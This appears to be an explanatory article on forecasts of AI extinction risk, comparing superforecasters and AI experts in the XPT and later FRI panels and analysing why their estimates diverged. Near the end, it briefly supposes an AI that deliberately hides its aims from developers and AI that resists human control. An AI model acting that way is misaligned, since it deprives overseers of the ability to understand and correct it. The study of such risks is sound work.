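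The first-stage median of 6% fits this suggestion, but the experts then moved away from 5%. Many experts also knew the earlier estimates before FRI listed them, and some may have helped produce that consensus. Anchoring should move everyone who sees a number towards it, so it could keep the groups apart only if it affected one of them much more strongly.

Anchoring could also have held forecasts down. FRI's documents mentioned Ord's 10% estimate and Carlsmith's similar figure. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, thought others had taken these as the most alarming answers a sensible person could give and had avoided going higher for fear of looking even crazier. If so, some experts' private estimates were higher than the ones they submitted.

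The public survey shows how unstable such numbers can be, since estimates were far lower once people had seen examples of very unlikely events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median for AI extinction by 2100 went from 2% to one in 30 million, and that the same people gave both answers.

Some people probably chose the lowest number on offer to express that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything could be, rather than to estimate its probability. When FRI removed the least likely events from its examples, several people again chose the lowest number. Karger's other example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist in an interview and put the chance of AI causing extinction at about 15%.

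If superforecasters and experts had the same difficulty, their forecasts of 0.38% and 3% might partly be different ways of writing "unlikely but worth worrying about", and arguments about AI would not remove that part of the difference. By September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group, so the effect on them could be large or negligible.

### Suspicion of hype

McCluskey was more worried about AI than most of the other superforecasters and tried to persuade them. Many suspected that recent progress was another round of hype. They remembered that earlier technologies, such as the internet, had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted, and concluded that whoever forecasts the biggest effects is usually wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

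This is a sensible rule for someone with no time to study a technology, and McCluskey admitted that he was not ready for it. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people might dismiss it. He wanted to show them what fraction of human thinking the most general AI could replace. His impression was that this share had grown from under 1% to about 10% in a decade, but he could not support it with evidence.

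Some sceptics thought the people worried about AI were the ones who didn't understand the subject. One participant with a low forecast wrote that most of the worried people he met understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with the serious criticisms of their position. Alexander sided with McCluskey and argued that even a clever newcomer could not absorb the subject in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One of his readers replied that the arguments that AI could cause extinction are not very difficult, and that the sceptics had understood them perfectly well and found them implausible.

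Superforecasters who distrusted hype about AI still expected it to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found little or no difference between superforecasters and experts on three questions about how AI would score by 2030 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The two groups disagreed about what a high score would mean. McCluskey thought some people saw the scores as signs of increasingly general intelligence, while others saw systems that developers had tuned for narrow tasks. FRI later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, which is evidence against the view that AI was overhyped in 2022. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that the systems will not kill everyone.

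### The organisers' explanation

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to how people reason when nobody can check their answers. They find it puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who weigh all the evidence impartially and adjust their probabilities accordingly. They find it less puzzling if people with limited time and attention look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed.

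A forecaster who dismisses a good counterargument about 2100 will never lose points for it. On an ordinary forecasting question, someone who predicts that a government will survive until December, and dismisses a teammate's warning that its coalition is splitting, may have a worse score by Christmas. In the 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues had already named slow feedback as one reason forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

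Alexander observed that experts and superforecasters gave similar and reasonable answers where there was historical data, for example on global warming, and diverged on things that had never happened. He calculated from past centuries a roughly 20% chance of a large natural pandemic by 2100, before allowing for better medicine. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, a much smaller ratio than on AI extinction.

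The article's more direct evidence is Karger and colleagues' finding that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. If wishful or fearful thinking grows when feedback is far off, long-range forecasts should be more extreme.

But an impartial reasoner could show the same difference between the short and the long run. Someone who believes that AI will improve exponentially expects the next two years to be fairly ordinary and the next fifty extraordinary. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that the start of such a curve is very hard to tell from a flat line. The finding about extreme forecasts also concerns only one side, while the article's explanation has to cover the superforecasters too, who were just as unmoved by the experts.

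### Why shared evidence need not produce agreement

Even ideal Bayesian reasoners can discuss the same evidence for months and remain far apart. They work with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if extinction is coming) / P(evidence if it is not).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one possibility. Suppose both groups see a worrying experiment and agree that it doubles the odds of AI extinction. A superforecaster at 0.38% has odds of 0.0038 to 1, which double to 0.0076 to 1, or a probability of 0.76%. An AI expert at 3% goes to 5.8%. The last column of the table shows the result after ten such experiments, if each independently doubles the odds.

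| | Before | After one doubling | After ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecaster | 0.38% | 0.76% | 80% |
| AI expert | 3% | 5.8% | 97% |
| Ratio | 7.9 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Gap (points) | 2.6 | 5.1 | 17 |

After one experiment, the ratio between the two people's probabilities has hardly changed and the gap in percentage points has almost doubled, even though both reasoned perfectly and agreed about what they saw. Only overwhelming evidence would bring their forecasts together, and in 2022 nobody had evidence that strong that extinction would or wouldn't happen.

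The same arithmetic shows that the experts' move from 6% to 3% may have had little to do with persuasion. Reassuring news that moved an expert that far would have lowered a superforecaster's forecast from 0.5% to about 0.24%. The gap between the two groups would then have fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8, close to the actual 2.6, even if neither side had learned anything from the other. Shared news cannot explain why the ratio between their forecasts fell from 12 to 8, but that was the smaller change.

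There was no reason to expect a common reading list to produce agreement. The puzzle that Karger and colleagues describe therefore narrows to why each group gave so little weight to the other group's different answer, when both had considered much the same evidence.

### What would have brought the groups together

A forecaster can treat another person's opinion as evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal reasoners start from the same assumptions, and each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. Real people do not start from the same assumptions, but a small amount of deference would have brought the two groups' forecasts much closer together. If superforecasters at 0.38% and experts at 3% had each given the other group's view a quarter of the weight, averaging the log odds, they would have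 arrived at about 0.64% and 1.8%. The ratio between the forecasts would have fallen from 7.9 to 2.8.

Some participants refused on principle to treat another person's opinion as evidence. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's belief was an opinion, not evidence. This objection is too strong, since the opinion of someone who has studied a subject is usually some evidence, but it is reasonable if the person would have held the same opinion whatever the facts were.

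Selection and suspicion of hype matter most here. A superforecaster who believes that people become AI risk experts because they are already worried will learn little from the experts' worry, and an expert who believes that superforecasters get their view of AI from newspaper headlines will learn little from their calm. Both can rationally keep their forecasts. They could still be wrong about how little the other side knows, but they had few ways to find out in teams whose members were mostly anonymous.

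Alexander considered in Astral Codex Ten whether the tournament should change his own forecast. He had put the risk of AI extinction at 33%, far above either group's forecast. He felt some obligation to defer, for the same reason that he wants people who deny the moon landings to defer to experts, but the arguments he had heard from the tournament did not impress him. He lowered his forecast to between 20% and 25%, roughly what he would get by giving a quarter of the weight to an estimate of 5% and the rest to his own. He then joked that the superforecasters and experts had themselves endorsed stubbornness by refusing to move towards each other.

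Forecasters can also come to agree by settling what the evidence means. Suppose the experts and superforecasters started with the same odds of extinction and saw the same three facts about AI, such as rising test scores, but the experts multiplied their odds by twice as much as the superforecasters did for each fact. Their odds would then differ by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, almost exactly the gap at the end of the XPT. Each fact they came to interpret the same way would halve that factor, and agreeing on all three would close the gap. More facts of the same kind would widen the gap if the groups kept interpreting them differently.

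Persuasion is slow because each doubt has to be dealt with separately. McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the person began to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the person had several similar doubts that he never got around to describing.

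## Which forecasters have proved more accurate

The XPT's superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely after months of argument, so deciding which group to believe requires other evidence. Some comes from reciprocal scoring, which measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, and some from the questions that have resolved since 2022. The best reciprocal scorers tended to be less worried about AI, but the experts have so far been more accurate about how fast AI would improve.

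### How well people predicted one another

Hadshar gives the median forecasts of the 16 superforecasters and five AI experts whose reciprocal scores were in the top fifth of their group.

| Outcome | By | Top-scoring superforecasters | All superforecasters | Top-scoring AI experts | All AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.5% | 5% |
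| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

The top-scoring AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts, and lower than the median for all superforecasters. The medians of the top scorers in the two groups differed by a factor of 2.7, compared with 8 for the full groups. If reciprocal scoring identifies good judges, the good judges in both groups mostly agreed that the probability was low. The forecasts for 2050 fit this less well, because the top-scoring experts put the probability of extinction by then 40 times as high as the top-scoring superforecasters did. There were only five top-scoring experts, so their median is the third-highest forecast, and replacing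 one person could have changed it a lot.

The general pattern does not depend on those five people. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored better than experts, and that in both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

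One possible reason is that people overestimate how much others agree with them. Depending on the scoring rule, this could penalise a worried forecaster far more than a calm one. Suppose two people know the true medians, 0.38% and 3%, but shift both predictions a tenth of the way towards their own forecasts. One thinks AI extinction is impossible and the other gives it a 30% chance. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points, the calm forecaster's penalty is 0.09 and the worried one's is 16. The penalties differ because a forecast can be at most three points below a median of 3% but much further above it. A rule based on ratios would also penalise extremely low predictions.

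Another, simpler objection to using the scores to choose between the groups is that the superforecasters' advantage may come from knowing their colleagues. They did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The experts came from several fields and many would not have known one another, which may explain why they had no similar advantage in predicting experts.

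Familiarity might even explain some of the pattern among the experts. An AI researcher who spends time with forecasters would know their views and might have come to share them. That researcher would score well and give low forecasts without necessarily understanding AI better than anyone else.

Nobody can yet check whether people with high reciprocal scores forecast 2100 more accurately, so the scores are only a weak reason to take the low forecasts seriously.

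### The first 38 outcomes

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in September 2025, scored the XPT forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, and both groups with educated members of the public and two simple algorithms.

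Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. Superforecasters and experts therefore had skill or at least took more care, but neither group had a general advantage that would justify trusting it over the other.

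Individual forecasters did not beat the two algorithms, one of which predicted no change while the other extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every time will still score worse than a rule that always says 0% if none of them happens, which has a probability of 0.98^20, or about 67%. Scoring worse than such a rule over a few years is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment about rare disasters.

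Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast beat individuals by about one standard deviation, which would put it near the 84th percentile on a bell curve. There was weak evidence that it beat the algorithm that assumed no change, but not that it beat the one that extended trends.

Experts and superforecasters tied overall partly because experts expected more technological progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

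Many superforecasters had assumed that whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology is usually wrong. That rule worked reasonably well for hydrogen and carbon capture but failed for AI.

### How far each group underestimated AI

FRI could compare the groups on four measures of AI ability. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. For the fourth measure, forecasters predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

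| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they were also surprised. They had put the odds against an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at more than ten to one.

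The last column gives the likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The four results are far from independent, because they all came from the same or closely related large language models, which improved faster than expected. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Counting the results as a single piece of evidence would give odds closer to 3 to 1. The true figure is between the two, and probably much closer to 3 than to 65.

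Participants received a random selection of the shorter-run questions, so few AI specialists may have answered each one. But the same pattern appeared in an earlier contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of AI test scores that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters from the company Hypermind did so by the widest margin. By the second year, the AI researchers' probabilities matched events more closely, while the superforecasters still forecast too little progress.

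Team 344 cited the excessive caution of Hypermind's forecasters in its rationale, so some XPT participants knew about it, but this was evidently not enough to correct the group's forecasts.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers.

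### What it cost to train the largest model

The XPT also asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts from all fields. Only five to seven AI specialists answered this and similar questions. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million to train GPT-4 by August 2022. If so, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was already too low when forecasting closed in October 2022.

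They had some excuse, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until the following March. Some teams wrote in their rationales that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and forecasters who gave low figures generally applied a modest multiplier to the cost of known projects. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls the XPT forecasts "much too conservative". It also suggests that forecasters may have overlooked unreleased models, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra thought might cost two to eight times as much as public ones.

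The experts' $60 million looks good beside the estimate for GPT-4, but they were forecasting for two years later. Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022, which means that it roughly tripled every year. If that trend had continued for two years after GPT-4, the largest run would have cost

$50 million × 10^(2 × 0.49) ≈ $480 million,

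or eight times the experts' median. Both groups expected the trend to slow sharply. Their forecasts imply that spending would grow by between about 6% and 20% a year from 2024 to 2030. Epoch AI's range, based on past growth, was 34% to 91%.

Hadshar tested how much these expectations matter by entering them in an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' forecasts for spending and improvements in algorithms, and 2065 with the superforecasters' forecasts. The growth rate of spending made the most difference, while the cost of the largest run in 2024 made very little. We therefore learn less about timelines from the question about 2024 than we will from the same question about 2030.

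Even with the superforecasters' cautious inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their own estimate in the closing survey was 3.8%. Hadshar thinks XPT forecasters would very likely have rejected the model's assumptions. If so, underestimating how fast spending would grow was only a small part of why superforecasters doubted that AI would transform the economy.

### From test scores to extinction

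FRI tested whether participants who were more accurate on resolved short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of various risks by 2100. Such a pattern for AI risk would be a direct reason to favour the more accurate forecasters' estimates. FRI ranked participants by accuracy, divided them into four equal bands, and compared the bands' median estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

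A modest correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk could have gone undetected. With about 160 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.16 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each person answered only some of the 38 questions, and luck has a large effect on scores from so few questions, which would make any true correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.16. The scores also combine questions on AI, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they might not identify people who understand AI especially well.

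A survey focused on AI also did not show either camp to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the forecasts of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead were mostly accurate. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference was not significant.

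The same forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual 0.6%. Forecasters who predict test scores well can still misjudge how companies and the public will respond, and those responses affect whether dangerous AI leads to a disaster.

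Fast progress bears most directly on only one factor in extinction risk, the chance that powerful AI arrives in time. In the XPT's closing survey, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and put extinction by 2100 at 1% if it did arrive. If recent progress convinced the median superforecaster that AGI by 2070 was certain, their extinction forecast would rise to 1%. That is more than four times the 0.225% the group gave in the tournament, but well below the 6% that AI experts gave on the assumption of AGI.

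The increase could be larger if AGI arrived very early. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% if AGI arrived by 2070. If it arrived in 2030 instead of the 2060s, more of that risk would fall before 2100, and researchers and governments would have had less time to prepare. A consistent superforecaster might then raise their estimate to between 1% and 3%, or higher if early arrival made the technology itself more dangerous.

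The test results therefore gave superforecasters good reason to raise their estimates, and they have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. But the results cannot show that the experts' 3% forecast for extinction was right, because no test measured whether AI will resist human control or whether people could contain it.

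### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. Hadshar also gives a median of 3% for the larger group of 12 to 15 experts from all fields, so the gap between superforecasters and experts depends heavily on which experts are included.

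If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because the experts also thought he was unlikely to. The question can therefore provide much stronger evidence against the superforecasters than against the experts. The outcome also depends on one person's judgment and his willingness to announce it.

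The question about advanced AI depends on when a system passes a list of tests. If one passes them all by 2030, it will have arrived within the AI experts' 90% range, which began in 2029, but before the superforecasters' range, which began in 2035.

Other questions cover labour force participation in OECD countries, US spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that the question on training costs also has a 2030 version. These measures will help show whether high test scores lead to large economic changes, which many superforecasters doubted.

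By the end of 2025, AI could match human experts on some open-ended machine learning problems. Epoch AI reports a best AI score of 1.13 on RE-Bench, based on five of the seven problems. RE-Bench is a set of such problems on which a score of 1 equals a baseline set by human experts. Epoch AI also notes that these problems give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore does not show that AI can improve itself without people, a possibility that some XPT teams feared.

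Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast on a test in which AI systems and people predict future events. The margins of error were too wide to show that any system was better.

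## What later panels forecast

In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. By spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters were giving almost the same forecasts for AGI. FRI's summaries include the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe but not the superforecasters', so it is less clear whether the two groups also agreed about the danger.

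### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts come from industry, academia and policy, and include 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

FRI recruited LEAP's experts largely from the leading people in their fields, whereas the XPT's experts had answered a notice and many had ties to effective altruism. LEAP's panel is much broader, though it still has some of that influence because some members work for organisations concerned with AI risk, such as GovAI. FRI also used "expert" more loosely for LEAP, where a fifth of the experts are economists, than for the XPT, where the AI experts were AI specialists.

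Profession made little difference to what LEAP's experts predicted about AI progress. In the first three surveys, FRI compared the four professions in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Those questions were about progress and adoption, so economists and computer scientists could still disagree about catastrophe.

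Panelists spend much less time on LEAP than participants spent on the XPT. The median time for a whole survey was 44 minutes, about as long as an XPT participant with 40 hours available could have given each question. LEAP also has no stage in which people try to persuade one another, and no prizes for doing so, so its results can show that opinions have changed but not whether argument changed them.

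### Agreement about AGI

For the survey of April and May 2026, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did.

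According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median forecast among both experts and superforecasters was an 80% chance of AGI. Assuming AGI happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Half of that 80% falls by the median year, so each group's forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and the five AI experts who answered gave 46%. In a rough comparison with LEAP, the superforecasters' forecast for mid-century about doubled and the experts' barely changed. During the tournament, only the experts had moved towards the other group. However, LEAP's definition excludes physical work, which makes it easier to meet than the one in the XPT's closing survey. FRI also planned to run LEAP for only three years, so it is unclear whose votes would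 decide the question in 2047.

Repeated answers from the same people are better evidence that superforecasters changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without any organised debate, presumably because AI kept improving. Even so, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

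On one measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The evaluation group METR tests AI on software tasks, which it grades by how long they would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. But in an earlier 2026 survey about AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups usually made similar forecasts, and that experts tended to predict more progress where they differed.

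Disagreement about when AGI would arrive accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the gap in the XPT's extinction forecasts. If nothing else had changed since 2022, agreement about AGI timing should therefore have narrowed that gap but not closed it.

### What the experts forecast for catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI catastrophe, using almost the same definition as in the XPT. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians without any assumption about progress.

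| LEAP experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% that LEAP's experts gave for 2100 falls between the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 and the superforecasters' 2.13%. Part of the XPT's gap may therefore have depended on which experts FRI recruited. If the XPT's experts had also given 5%, their forecast would have been 2.3 times the superforecasters' instead of 5.6 times. But nobody knows what LEAP's experts would have said in 2022, before AI progressed faster than most people expected and several years passed without a catastrophe.

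LEAP's experts forecast 0.3% for 2030, close to the 0.35% from the XPT's AI experts. But LEAP's forecast covers about four and a half years instead of eight, so it implies roughly one and a half times as much risk per year.

Without the superforecaster medians, it is unclear whether the two groups still disagree about risk now that they agree about AGI. The superforecasters' other answers give only hints. Superforecasters were slightly more likely than experts to expect a smaller AI disaster by 2050, and more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (69.8% compared with 57.5%). Both views are compatible with putting the chance of AI killing 800 million people at either 0.5% or 5%.

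FRI's summaries may also lose detail from the full reports. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that an earlier LEAP summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the subject, but its complaint is a reason not to guess at the missing numbers.

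### How much depends on the speed of progress

The experts' forecasts for the two scenarios, 2% and 10% by 2100, are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the XPT. Disagreement about the speed of AI progress could therefore produce a gap of that size between people who agree about everything else. It probably did not produce the whole gap in 2022, because superforecasters were not certain that progress would be slow and AI experts were not certain that it would be rapid. The XPT's closing survey also found a large gap in extinction forecasts even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

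The Forecasting Research Institute describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as risky as the slow one. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. These ratios don't isolate the effect of speed, because rapid progress may be more likely if governments impose few rules, and the lack of rules would be dangerous at any speed.

Calculating an overall risk from the two scenarios requires knowing how likely each one is, which LEAP's best-known figures do not show. In the first survey, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description in December 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. FRI at first reported these as the probabilities of the scenarios. Critics pointed out that a scenario can be the closest of three even if many of its details never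 come true, and that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist could be certain that most people will choose "moderate" and still answer 23% for "rapid". FRI corrected the wording. The mistake does not affect the 5% overall forecast, which FRI asked for separately.

Events since then make the rapid scenario look more likely than many panelists thought. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* An expert who has since become more confident of rapid progress should move from 5% towards 10%, even without new evidence about alignment.

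Experts also attributed a larger share of the total risk to AI when they assumed faster progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Some of this disagreement is about labelling. If terrorists designed a pandemic with AI's help, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe, while another might blame the terrorists.

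The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun asking AI models for the same kind of forecast. In September 2026, the median of four leading models was 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models gave 19% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Both figures for 2100 are nearly identical to the XPT experts' medians of 12% and 20%. The models may have learned those figures from published accounts of the tournament, so the agreement adds little evidence.

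### Time to adapt

In LEAP's written rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

FRI also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median probability of one by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if one occurs, would come by 2035. Experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, so they thought a serious warning of this kind was far more likely.

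The warning might concern the wrong problem. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If an AI error shut down a power grid and 50 people died, regulators might require utilities to keep manual controls, but that would do little to address an AI that deliberately hid its aims from its developers. People may also dispute whether AI was to blame, as they have over the strike on a school in Minab.

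Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

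Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. It still shows that a government can act quickly against a particular system, which supports the optimists, but a fast-moving disaster might not leave time to act after release.

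Forecasters can expect restrictions without expecting them to work. A ban on public release would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and a government could restrict one model while a developer in another country released a similar one. FRI's summary does not give forecasts of catastrophe with and without a restriction, so it does not show how much protection the experts expected from one.

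### The view of AI safety leaders

People who lead work on AI safety gave much higher probabilities. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

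This 25% cannot be compared directly with the 5% from LEAP's experts. The summit's question included a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control. LEAP's question left that out and instead included a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover. The summit's question also did not require AI to be the cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently, and some did not think it would necessarily be bad.

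The respondents were also a highly selected group, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom lead organisations devoted to it. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views and had given them memos that could influence their answers. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

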